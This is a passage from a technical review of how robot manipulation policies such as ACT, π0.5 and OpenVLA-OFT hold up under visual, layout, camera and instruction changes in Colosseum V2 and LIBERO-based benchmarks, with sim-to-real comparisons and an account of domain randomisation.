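The researchers compared two policies. ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) is a small model with an image encoder of about 11 million parameters, and it learned only from the benchmark's demonstrations. π0.5 is a VLA with an image encoder of about 400 million parameters, and its developers had pretrained it on web and robot data. The researchers trained both policies on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task, then ran 200 episodes of each task under each condition.

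| Policy | Nothing changed | Average loss from visual changes | Share of successes lost with random object poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, one arm | 29.2% | 28.6 points | 21.8% |
| π0.5, one arm | 21.2% | 7.7 points | 12.9% |
| ACT, two arms | 44.5% | 29.1 points | 40.9% |
| π0.5, two arms | 12.6% | 9.9 points | 51.4% |

Visual changes lowered ACT's score by about three to four times as many points as π0.5's. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5's pretraining and larger image encoder made it more robust. ACT still did better when nothing was changed, especially with two arms. The researchers suggest that ACT may have fitted closely to these tasks, while π0.5 kept more general behaviour that lowered its score on them, or that a model as large as π0.5 may need more than 100 demonstrations per task.

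The training set-ups could also explain some of the difference. For the one-arm tasks, ACT trained for 130,000 steps with 256 examples per step, or about 33 million examples, counting repeats. π0.5 trained for 500,000 steps with 4 examples per step, or 2 million. For the two-arm tasks, the totals were about 59 million and 1 million. ACT's learning rate was ten times π0.5's throughout. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may have contributed, but say that each configuration follows standard practice for its type of model. π0.5 had its lowest score on the two-arm tasks, for which it also trained on the fewest examples, so it may have been undertrained. Training it for longer would test this.

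Rephrasing the instruction lowered ACT's success by less than 1%, and even random words made almost no difference. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignores the instruction altogether, in which case its small loss does not indicate a useful kind of robustness. ACT could ignore the instruction if it can identify the task from the objects on the table, much as the VLA in Xing and colleagues' experiment identified the task from the viewpoint. By contrast, π0.5 with two arms lost 64% of its successes when the instruction was rephrased and 91% when it consisted of random words.

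### Points lost and shares lost

Suppose one policy's success rate falls from 80% to 60% and another's falls from 20% to 5%. The first loses more points, 20 compared with 15, but keeps three quarters of its successes, while the second keeps a quarter. The generalisation gap is the absolute loss in points. Dividing it by the success rate before the change gives the relative loss, which can rank policies in the opposite order.

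With two arms, π0.5 started with an average success rate of 12.6% across all tasks, so it could lose at most 12.6 points, while ACT could lose up to 44.5. Dividing the average losses from visual changes by these starting rates gives a relative loss of 78% for π0.5 and 65% for ACT, which would make π0.5 the less robust of the two.

Those figures exaggerate the relative losses, however, because Morgan and colleagues' averages for each kind of change include only tasks with a starting success rate of at least 10%, which raises the average starting rate above that for all tasks. For π0.5 with two arms, the paper gives the loss from a rephrased instruction as 24.0% in one place and as a relative loss of 63.6% in another. These are consistent if the first figure is in percentage points and the starting rate on the included tasks was about 38%. On that rough estimate, π0.5 lost about a quarter of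 its successes to visual changes. ACT lost between 29% and 65%, since its starting rate on the included tasks was between 44.5% and 100%. π0.5 was therefore probably more robust in relative terms too, but by less than the threefold difference in points suggests. This comparison is uncertain because the 10% rule may have selected different tasks for each policy.

Someone choosing a policy would care most about its success rate after a change. With two arms, ACT would still succeed in at least about 15% of episodes after an average visual change, which is more than π0.5 achieved with nothing changed. With one arm, the published averages are not enough to tell which policy would do better.

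Relative losses also become unreliable when the starting rate is low. On a task with 12.6% success, 200 episodes give a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points, more than a third of the starting rate. Sedlacek and colleagues had a similar problem with GR00T N1.5, one of their three VLAs. It made so little progress under normal conditions that they could learn little from how changes affected it, so they based their conclusions about individual models on the other two. The relative loss is undefined when the starting rate is zero, as it was for some tasks in the original Colosseum.

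### When the objects move

The original Colosseum, like Factor World, varied object positions during training, so a new position at test time was not a distribution shift. Colosseum V2 treats random starting poses as a separate change, which lowered success more than the other two changes to object size and pose. With two arms, π0.5 lost about half its successes and ACT lost about 41%.

Both policies lost a larger share with two arms than with one. Morgan and colleagues suggest that two arms demand more spatial reasoning because the policy has more movements to choose from. They also point out that the one-arm policies specified where the gripper should go, while the two-arm policies specified the angle of every joint.

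Resizing objects had a much milder effect and sometimes made tasks easier, as when a larger banana was easier to scoop up. Averaging the results can therefore hide the losses from moving objects. For π0.5 with two arms, the average relative loss over all three changes was only 4.1%, even though random poses alone caused a 51.4% loss.

Whether changes in appearance or object placement did more harm depended on the policy. ACT with one arm lost at least 28.6% of its successes under the average visual change and 21.8% when objects moved. π0.5 with two arms probably lost about twice as many successes when objects moved as it did under visual changes, if the estimate of a quarter is right. Sedlacek and colleagues' results for pretrained models are similar, with object position the second most harmful of their 15 changes and lighting the fourteenth. This makes sense if pretraining on images mainly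 improves recognition, which is not enough when the layout changes.

### From a simulated arm to a real one

Running 200 episodes for every task and condition is practical only in simulation. To find out whether the results apply to real robots, Morgan and colleagues reproduced five of the one-arm tasks on hardware. They trained one ACT policy on 60 demonstrations per task and tested it 20 times on each task under each of seven conditions. The conditions were the unaltered scene, a missing instruction, a different object size, and new colours for the object, background, light and table.

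Across the 35 combinations, R² was 0.49, which means that a straight line relating simulated to real success rates accounts for about half of their variation. The best-fitting line is

simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1.

On this line, a real success rate of 20% corresponds to a simulated rate of 32%, and a real rate of 80% to a simulated rate of 84%. Simulation therefore overestimated success most where the real robot did badly. Some of the scatter around the line comes from the small number of real attempts, since a success rate measured over 20 attempts has a margin of error of about 22 points when the true rate is 50%.

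Simulation and hardware agreed more closely on relative robustness, calculated separately for each by dividing the success rate after a change by the rate in the unaltered scene. The resulting percentages differed by 12.3 points on average. If a policy keeps 90% of its success under one simulated change and 40% under another, the second change is probably worse on a real robot too, but simulation cannot reliably rank two changes under which the policy keeps 90% and 80%.

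The hardware check did not include π0.5, moved cameras or random object poses. Within this study, the findings that π0.5 is visually more robust than ACT and that moved objects greatly reduce performance therefore rest on simulation alone. Morgan and colleagues call for hardware tests with more policies, tasks and changes.

Other comparisons provide some support. Pumacay and colleagues tested PerAct on four real tasks and found an R² of 0.614 between simulated and real results. Agreement was best for table colour and weaker for camera pose and object colour. Sedlacek and colleagues ran the same three VLAs in nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts and found strong correlations overall and under individual changes, including changes in object position. They had adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements much as the real one did.

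Li, Hsu and colleagues argue that a simulator mainly needs to rank policies correctly, so they measure how large its ranking mistakes are. For each policy i, they find the policies that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, and take the largest real difference in success |R_i − R_j| among them. The mean maximum rank violation is the average of these values over all policies. For six policies on a real robot, it was 5.6 points with their best simulated tests. Ranking the same policies by how accurately they predicted the actions in recorded demonstrations gave 37.5 points, so prediction error on recordings was a poor guide to success.

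They also used simulation to predict a weakness that nobody had yet tested on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one realistic colouring of the arm and in none with the simulator's original colouring. RT-1-X, a policy trained on the same collection of robot data, was less sensitive to the arm's colouring. When they then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

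### A humanoid in dim light

*HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes a small real-world comparison of lighting and layout changes. A humanoid robot had to pick up a box from a bed, carry it to a round table and put it down. The researchers dimmed the lights in one test and moved the table by 30 cm in another. Their model, HAF-VLA, builds on π0.5 and plans walking first, then waist movements, then the arms and hands. The baseline was the ordinary π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

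| Condition | HAF-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Dimmed lighting | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Table moved 30 cm | 73.3% | 40.0% |

These scores average partial marks over 10 attempts, so they are not success rates. In each attempt, the robot earned a third of the marks for lifting the box, a third for reaching the table without a collision and a third for placing the box, so missing one stage lowered the score by 3.3 points. When the lighting was dimmed, HAF-VLA completed one fewer of the 30 stages and π0.5 completed three fewer. When the table was moved, HAF-VLA completed four fewer and π0.5 completed nine fewer.

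With so few attempts, the difference for HAF-VLA could be chance, though the larger difference for π0.5 agrees with the simulated results for pretrained models. Under normal conditions, ACT scored higher than π0.5 in Colosseum V2, but π0.5 averaged 53.3% and ACT 25.6% on the humanoid study's six main tasks, so ACT's advantage does not hold for every robot and training set-up. The comparison between lighting and layout also depends on the size of each change. The two have no common scale, and a much darker room or a table moved by only 5 cm could reverse the order.

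## The LIBERO benchmark: near-perfect scores and altered tests

LIBERO is the usual benchmark for comparing VLAs in simulation. A robot arm follows instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate", and the best policies now succeed in more than 95% of episodes. Several teams have altered the tasks to check what these scores measure, and some of the policies fail most of the time on the altered versions.

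### What a LIBERO score measures

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed the benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should build on the earlier ones without forgetting them. They created 130 tasks and recorded 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA researchers mostly use 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten:

- Spatial: the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and only its location distinguishes it from a second, identical bowl.
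- Object: each task names a different object to pick up and put in a basket.
- Goal: the objects and their arrangement stay the same, but each task has a different goal.
- Long: each task has several steps, such as putting two moka pots on a stove.

Locations, objects and goals therefore change from one task to the next. For a robot that learns the tasks in sequence, each new task is a distribution shift. But researchers usually train a VLA on all the tasks in a suite and then test it on the same tasks, which removes the shift. The remaining differences between training and test are small. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) notes that LIBERO places each object within a region 2 to 5 cm wide. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that demonstrations of the same task follow very similar paths. So a policy could score well by recognising which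 task it faces and repeating a memorised movement with minor corrections.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. Their study appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The changes were:

- new textures on the table, walls and floor ("background")
- light with a different colour, direction or reflection, or without shadows
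- blur, fog and similar image distortions ("noise")
- a new position, angle or distance for the camera that films the whole scene
- a new starting pose for the arm
- extra objects on the table, or a moved target ("layout")
- an instruction rewritten by a language model

OpenVLA is a VLA that has a 7-billion-parameter language model and was pretrained on about 970,000 robot recordings. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that predicts several movements at once and also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist. For comparison, Fei and colleagues trained a version without the wrist camera.

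| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | OpenVLA | Average loss, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 76.5% | – |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 25.3% | 23 points |
| Light | 85.8% | 68.2% | 4.4% | 30 points |
| Instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 26.8% | 25 points |
| Layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 30 points |
| Noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 19.3% | 40 points |
| Camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 1.1% | 62 points |
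| Starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 4.1% | 60 points |

New backgrounds lowered the success rate by 5 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 51 for OpenVLA, while new lighting lowered it by 11 and 72 points, respectively. OpenVLA-OFT builds on OpenVLA and both learned the same tasks, so the harm from a change in appearance depends heavily on the details of the policy.

Changing the arm's starting pose hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than any other change, although every object stayed in place. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor understanding of how the arm moves. Another explanation is that the demonstrations probably begin from nearly the same pose every time, so an arm that starts elsewhere is in a situation they don't cover. An imitation learner has the same problem after a mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

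As in the other manipulation studies, the ranking depends partly on how large each change was. The camera, for example, could move 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance. Most people would call that large, though the paper describes its changes as modest.

### What the wrist camera contributes

Some policies lost only about 10 points under new light. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero, so the policies did rely on vision. When they blacked out only the scene camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. They conclude that the wrist camera protects the policy because its close view of the gripper and object changes little under new light.

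The comparison between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT supports this. Removing the wrist camera increased the drop in score under new light from 11 to 27 points, and the drop from a moved scene camera from 37 to 79. But OpenVLA, which also has no wrist camera, scored 4.4% under new light, compared with 68.2% for OpenVLA-OFT without one. Something else in the newer model's design or training must account for most of that difference.

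*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark that uses eight of the LIBERO tasks, found the opposite effect for a moved camera. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under the camera change was 15% with a wrist camera and 65% without one. When an object blocked the scene camera's view of the target, the version with a wrist camera did better, at 66% against 2%. The results for a moved camera probably differ because Fei and colleagues moved only the scene camera, whereas the affected cameras in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* vary from case to case. A policy that relies on close-up images from the wrist camera may fail when that camera is out of position. A second camera therefore helps when the first one fails, but it also adds another camera position that the policy depends on.

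### Memorised positions

Fei and colleagues tested the two parts of their layout change separately. Adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected five of the models, but moving the target lowered success substantially. They conclude that the models had learned where the targets usually are rather than what they look like. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that policies reached for the target's usual place after it had moved, and even grasped there when the target was missing. The paper cautions that such observations do not prove memorisation. A policy may recognise an object in its new place and still lack the skill to pick it up there.

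Emukpere and colleagues used a simpler task to distinguish between these explanations. Five objects lie on a table, and the robot must grasp the one named in the instruction. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, at four levels of variation in object placement. They measured how often it grasped the named object, how often it grasped any object, and how often the gripper ended within 5 cm of the named object.

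| Where each object could lie | Grasped named object | Grasped any object | Ended near named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Own region of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Own region of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm surface | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The smallest regions resemble LIBERO's. In them, a policy that always moved to the middle of the correct region would end at most 3.6 cm from the object without looking for it. In the 12 × 16 cm regions, the same policy would end within 5 cm of the object only about half the time, even if one of the five objects never moved. SmolVLA ended within 5 cm every time, so it was using its cameras to find the object within a familiar region. But it seldom found objects once they could lie anywhere.

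The researchers interpret the results as showing that the models can still grasp but no longer link words to objects. The results at the intermediate levels only partly fit this interpretation, because the gripper usually reached the right object but then failed to grasp it. With fully random placement, the arm seldom grasped anything and often moved smoothly towards arbitrary spots. Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help SmolVLA. The task was feasible, since reinforcement learning agents given the objects' true positions succeeded in 85% to 98% of episodes.

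A second experiment gives clearer evidence of memorised positions. Each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two during the test, so the policy had seen every object and every region, but not the test combinations. Its success rate fell from 44% on familiar combinations to 0% on new ones, and the share of episodes in which it ended near the named object fell from 100% to 2%. It still grasped some object in 31% of episodes with new combinations. The test regions were no harder to reach, so the policy had associated each object's name with the regions where it had seen that object.

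Newer policies do better when the target has been moved. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, with the target shifted or rotated before the episode, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 36% of episodes, while two newer VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, succeeded in about 73%. But π0.5's tolerance for moved objects is limited, since it reached only 6% in Emukpere and colleagues' fully random setting. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, which tests new combinations of familiar elements separately from new domains. π0.5 was the best policy on this benchmark, with 64.0% on the compositional tests of spatial arrangement and 21.2% on those of tasks.

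### More varied demonstrations

If policies memorise positions because LIBERO's demonstrations are so alike, more varied demonstrations should help. Wang and colleagues recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene had six tasks on average, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO, so a policy could not infer the task from the scene alone. They fine-tuned five VLAs on these demonstrations and tested them at five levels, each adding a change to those in the level before.

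| Level | What it adds | Average of five VLAs | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small movements of objects | 39.4% | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger movements | 29.6% | 53.2% |
| 3 | Rearranged scene, with extra objects | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and objects | 11.5% | 24.1% |
| 5 | Rephrased instruction | 8.2% | 18.0% |

Rearranging the scene reduced success the most on both measures, by 12.7 points and by 43% of the successes that remained. This is consistent with the evidence that policies rely on familiar positions. The ranking of the other steps depends on the measure. Rephrasing the instruction lowered the success rate by only 3 points, the smallest drop of any step, but it removed 28% of the remaining successes, more than the 25% lost to larger movements at level 2.

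The low scores at level 1 need a different explanation, because those scenes closely resemble the training scenes. The dataset has only about four demonstrations per task, compared with LIBERO's 50, and the robot had to finish within 1.1 times the average human time. Extending the time limit to about 1.3 times the human average raised success, but extending it further made little difference. Policies that score over 90% on LIBERO may therefore need its many near-identical demonstrations to do so.

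### Instructions that a policy can ignore

Rewriting the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score less than most other changes did. Fei and colleagues then removed the instruction altogether to check whether the model was ignoring it, as ACT may have done in Colosseum V2. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, but much worse on the Long suite.

They then asked for a different object in the same scene and changed the success criterion to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, usually because the policy still carried out the original task. When the instruction named butter, for example, the policy put the alphabet soup in the basket. Like the VLA that inferred its task from the viewpoint in Xing and colleagues' experiment, it had learned a cue that identified the task without the instruction.

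This shortcut should work only where the scene reveals the task, which can be tested by comparing LIBERO's suites. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one arrangement of objects, so the first image cannot show which task the robot should do. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of episodes on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite, and nine of the ten models scored lower on Goal than on Object. The Goal suite is not simply harder, since OpenVLA-OFT did better there than on the Object suite under new light and with a moved camera. Most of these policies therefore use the instruction when they need it, but they understand unfamiliar wording poorly, and the other suites partly hide this weakness.

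### How pairs of changes interact

Fei and colleagues also ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of the 15 possible pairs. They left out rewritten instructions because a policy that ignores its instructions would give misleading results.

To measure whether two changes reinforce each other, they use four success rates: s₀₀ with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ with one of them, and s₁₁ with both. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives shares p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁, which add up to 1. The interaction is then

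Δ = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁).

Because the shares add up to 1, this simplifies to p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁. It is zero when s₁₁/s₀₀ = (s₁₀/s₀₀)(s₀₁/s₀₀), the multiplication rule that predicted PPO's result in the repainted houses. A negative Δ means the two changes together do more harm than the rule predicts.

Δ was negative for all 15 pairs, and statistically significant for 12. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of episodes with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If it succeeds in 97.1% of unaltered episodes, the rule predicts 50.6% success with both changes together, but the measured rate was 37.7%. Across all pairs, measured rates were 3 to 13 points below the prediction. Differences between tasks are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because if some tasks were fragile under every change and others robust, the same episodes would tend to fail under both changes, and the combined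 rate would be higher than predicted.

Every pair of changes tested here did more harm than the worse change alone, which contradicts the 2023 finding by Xie and colleagues that most pairs do not. A policy that tolerates either change alone may have little margin left for a second, though the experiment does not show how this happens inside the network.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports an even steeper fall for one pair of changes. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 99% of episodes when only the fit between an object and its container changed or only an object's colour changed, but in just 9% to 13% when both changed. For comparison, a policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and never the others would score 12.5%. Five quite different policies are unlikely to share a weakness to that degree, so a problem in the combined scenes may have caused the low scores.

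### Seventeen policies under 42 changes

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies under 22 static changes, made before the episode starts, and 20 changes made while the robot is working. The static changes include different object shapes, narrower paths, degraded images and delayed control signals. The mid-task changes include moving the target as the arm approaches, cutting off a camera and making the robot drop what it carries. The researchers checked by hand that the altered tasks were still possible.

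The static changes lowered success by 32.1 points on average and the mid-task changes by 26.5. These averages do not show which timing is harder, because the two lists contain different changes. When the same kind of change appears in both lists, either timing can be harder. LingBot-VA, a policy built on a model that predicts future images, succeeded in 57% of episodes when the place to put the object moved before the task and in 29% when it moved during the task. When the camera changed, it succeeded in 6% of episodes if the change came before the task and in 61% if it came during the task.

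A policy that uses action chunks may respond to a change too late, but more frequent observations did not reliably help. Under five mid-task changes, five policies averaged 21.6% success when they carried out each whole chunk before the next observation, 24.1% when they carried out half of it, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

### Can the ordinary score predict robustness?

Across all 17 policies, the success rate on unaltered tasks predicts the average success rate under static changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.89. Much of this correlation comes from two weak policies, OpenVLA and π0, and it drops to 0.64 without them. OpenVLA scored 64.6% on unaltered tasks and 33.9% on altered ones, while π0 scored 63.8% and 38.6%.

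The ordinary score is of little use for comparing the best policies. Five policies scored between 97.1% and 98.5% on unaltered tasks, but their averages under static changes ranged from 55.9% to 71.2%. The table shows these averages and the scores for four of the individual changes, averaged over the four suites. LingBot-VA, Cosmos Policy and FastWAM all build on models that predict future images.

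| Policy | Unaltered | All static changes | Scene appearance | Moved target | Moved camera | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 90.0% | 36.2% | 15.4% | 94.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 93.3% | 72.5% | 16.3% | 95.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 95.8% | 64.2% | 38.3% | 95.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 92.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 94.2% | 60.4% | 6.3% | 80.8% |

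Changing the scene's colours, contrast or lighting lowered each policy's success rate by less than 8 points. Moving the target or camera lowered it far more, and the size of the drop differed clearly between policies. Noise, blur and compression reduced FastWAM's success rate from 97.8% to 9.8%, a weakness that the other policies did not share and that its score on unaltered tasks did not reveal.

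*LIBERO-Plus* shows a similar pattern. Across its ten models, the correlation between the original score and the benchmark's total is 0.84. But six models that scored between 94.2% and 97.6% on the original tasks have totals between 42.9% and 69.6%. These results are a useful check on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where π0 scored only 63.8% on unaltered tasks, compared with 94.2% in *LIBERO-Plus*. Different tasks may explain that gap, but so could a problem with the set-up in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which would have lowered π0's scores on both unaltered and altered tasks and strengthened the correlation there.

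### Accuracy on the line

Image classifiers often behave much more predictably. Mathematical theory alone gives only the bound

|acc_D − acc_D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where acc_D and acc_D′ are a model's accuracies on the old and new data, and d is a distance between the two distributions. When the distance is large, two models with the same accuracy on the old data could differ widely on the new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined whether they do. They trained models of many kinds and sizes on the same data, then plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line was usually well below equal accuracy, so models still lost performance, but the loss was predictable.

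In a test by Miller and colleagues that is close to robot vision, models estimated the pose of household objects in computer-generated images and then faced new lighting and textures. Across 39 models, the R² between the original and new scores was 0.975. This was measured on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, so that the step from 97.1% to 98.5% is as large as the step from 50% to 61%. The same calculation for the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives an R² of about 0.74, or 0.45 without the two weakest. The crowding of scores near 100% is therefore not the only reason LIBERO scores predict so poorly.

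Several differences between the two studies could explain the weaker relationship. Miller and colleagues mostly compared models trained on the same data, whereas the robot policies differ in pretraining, cameras and how they choose actions. On wildlife-camera photographs, Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a mixture of the two would not lie on one line. The average in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also combines appearance changes with moved objects and delayed controls, which test different abilities.

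Even for image classifiers, accuracy on new data does not always have a linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images, then tested them on images from another hospital. Staining and imaging methods differ between hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar data had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new images.

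Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe when the relationship can reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. This can happen when the training data contain errors and the inputs include features irrelevant to the task. A model that fits the errors has to use the irrelevant features, so it makes more mistakes when those features change. Simple shortcuts can have a similar effect when a model learns them instead of the more complex features that matter. The paper proves a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under new conditions. LIBERO's fixed positions offer many shortcuts, but nobody has shown that policies trained on LIBERO meet the conditions of the proof, and their scores do not show a reversal.

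### Does robustness training carry over to another benchmark?

Fei and colleagues also tried to make a policy more robust. They replayed the original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, which gave them more than 20,000 recordings. After fine-tuning on these recordings, OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.5% overall on *LIBERO-Plus*, compared with 67.9% for a version trained jointly on the four original suites.

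| Change | Without the extra data | With the extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |

Improvement on the camera tests accounts for about half of the gain in the total score, when each category is weighted by its number of tests. The new training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by 5 degrees, so the images were different but the challenge was very similar. The training data contained no moved targets or new starting poses, because replaying a recorded movement would often fail in those cases. Starting pose remained the weakest category.

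*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested both versions under its own static changes, and the advantage disappeared. The version with the extra data scored 59.2%, and the one without it scored 59.3%. Under mid-task changes, they scored 63.8% and 64.3%. Many of the benchmark's changes, such as delayed controls and reshaped objects, were missing from the extra training data, so a smaller gain would be expected. But the extra data didn't help even when the camera was moved, with 10% success compared with 14% without it. If the benchmark often moves the wrist camera, training with a moving scene camera may have helped little. The policy would then have learned to handle a particular range of viewpoints rather than changes of viewpoint in general.

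Wang and colleagues found a more extreme failure to transfer. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0.9% of episodes at the first level of *LIBERO-X* when fine-tuned on the *LIBERO-Plus* data, compared with 29.0% when fine-tuned on their own much smaller dataset. They attribute the difference to the variety of movements in their data, which human operators recorded for the purpose. The *LIBERO-Plus* data replays old demonstrations, which changes what the robot sees but not what it does. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of varied movements, because the first level closely resembles the training scenes of *LIBERO-X* and so favours the policy trained on them. A fairer test would train on equally varied movements from other scenes.

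Robustness training can transfer to new tasks when the kind of change stays the same. The *LIBERO-Pro2.0* team fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and 800 altered ones covering five kinds of change. They then tested it under the same kinds of change on tasks absent from the altered demonstrations.

| Kind of change | π0.5 before | π0.5 after |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the arm's path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
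| Different robot pose | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Moved camera | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Moved target | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Moved destination | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

More than two thirds of the average gain came from obstacles. The demonstrations with obstacles showed the arm taking a different route, which the policy could not have learned from replays of an old movement. The policy still failed in about four out of five episodes with a moved camera, even though it had been trained with moved cameras on other tasks.

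## Training on random textures and altered images

Fine-tuning on the *LIBERO-Plus* recordings made a policy robust mainly to the kind of camera movement included in them. A simulator can easily vary many more properties of a scene, and domain randomisation does so to prepare a policy for the real world. Image augmentation applies the same idea to existing images by shifting, recolouring or partly repainting them.

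### How domain randomisation works

An engineer first lists the properties in which the simulator may differ from reality, such as textures, lights and camera position, and chooses a range for each. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random value for every property from its range.
2. Build the scene with these values and render what the camera would see.
3. Train the network on the result, using the correct answers or rewards that the simulator supplies.

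In reinforcement learning, the random values usually stay fixed throughout an episode. A network that processes single images can get new values for every image. After training, the engineer runs the network on the real robot without having shown it any real images of the task.

Let s again be the physical situation, v the visual style and φ the camera. For a policy π that learns from correct actions, training minimises the average error

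E_s E_{v∼P} [ ℓ(π(φ(s, v)), a*(s)) ],

where P is the distribution of random styles, a*(s) is the correct action and ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from it. The correct action does not depend on v. If the images always show the situation clearly, the policy with the lowest error therefore takes the same action in every style that P produces. A colour shortcut that costs nothing in a simulator with one style now causes errors. But the formula says nothing about styles outside P, so the method relies on reality being inside that range or close to it.

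### Finding a block on a table

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to locating objects. Their network takes one webcam image and outputs the coordinates of a particular object, such as a cube or a cone. Ordinary motion-planning software, rather than a learned policy, then moves the robot's arm.

Each training image showed the object on a table with up to ten distractor objects. The researchers did not try to make the images realistic. They gave every surface a random texture (a single colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern), varied the lights, moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm and turned it by up to about 6 degrees.

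On 480 real photographs of eight objects, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The larger error was still small enough for grasping. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

The number of textures mattered a great deal. With 10,000 training images, accuracy became much worse when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 different textures. With 1,000 textures, 10,000 images worked about as well as 1,000, so showing more object positions in the same textures added little. The researchers also removed other parts of the method one at a time and measured the average error on real images:

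| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 cm | 1.8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| No random image noise | 1.4 cm | 1.9 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 cm | 2.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
| No distractors | 1.5 cm | 7.2 cm | 7.4 cm |

Training without distractors made the error on a cluttered table four times as large but hardly changed the error on an empty table. Random camera positions in training helped a little, even though the real camera never moved. The researchers had only roughly matched its position in the simulator, and the random positions probably made up for the mismatch.

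For each experiment, Tobin and colleagues reported results for the best of several combinations of training settings. If they chose that combination by its error on the real photographs, the figures are somewhat optimistic, because a user with no real data could not choose it that way.

### A drone and a robot hand

In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) flew a real drone with a policy trained in simulated corridors. The nine training corridors had random wall textures, lights and furniture. The network divides the camera image into a grid of 41 × 41 cells. For each cell, it estimates how well the drone would avoid collisions if it flew in that direction, and the drone flies towards the cell with the best estimate.

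In a real corridor about 3 metres wide, the drone collided six times in 164 metres. In another about 2 metres wide, with glossy walls and stronger air currents, it collided four times in 55 metres. Over similar distances, a simpler network that only detected whether there was a metre of free space collided 13 times in the wider corridor and seven times in the narrower one. Both networks learned from randomised images, so this comparison shows the benefit of reinforcement learning, not of random textures.

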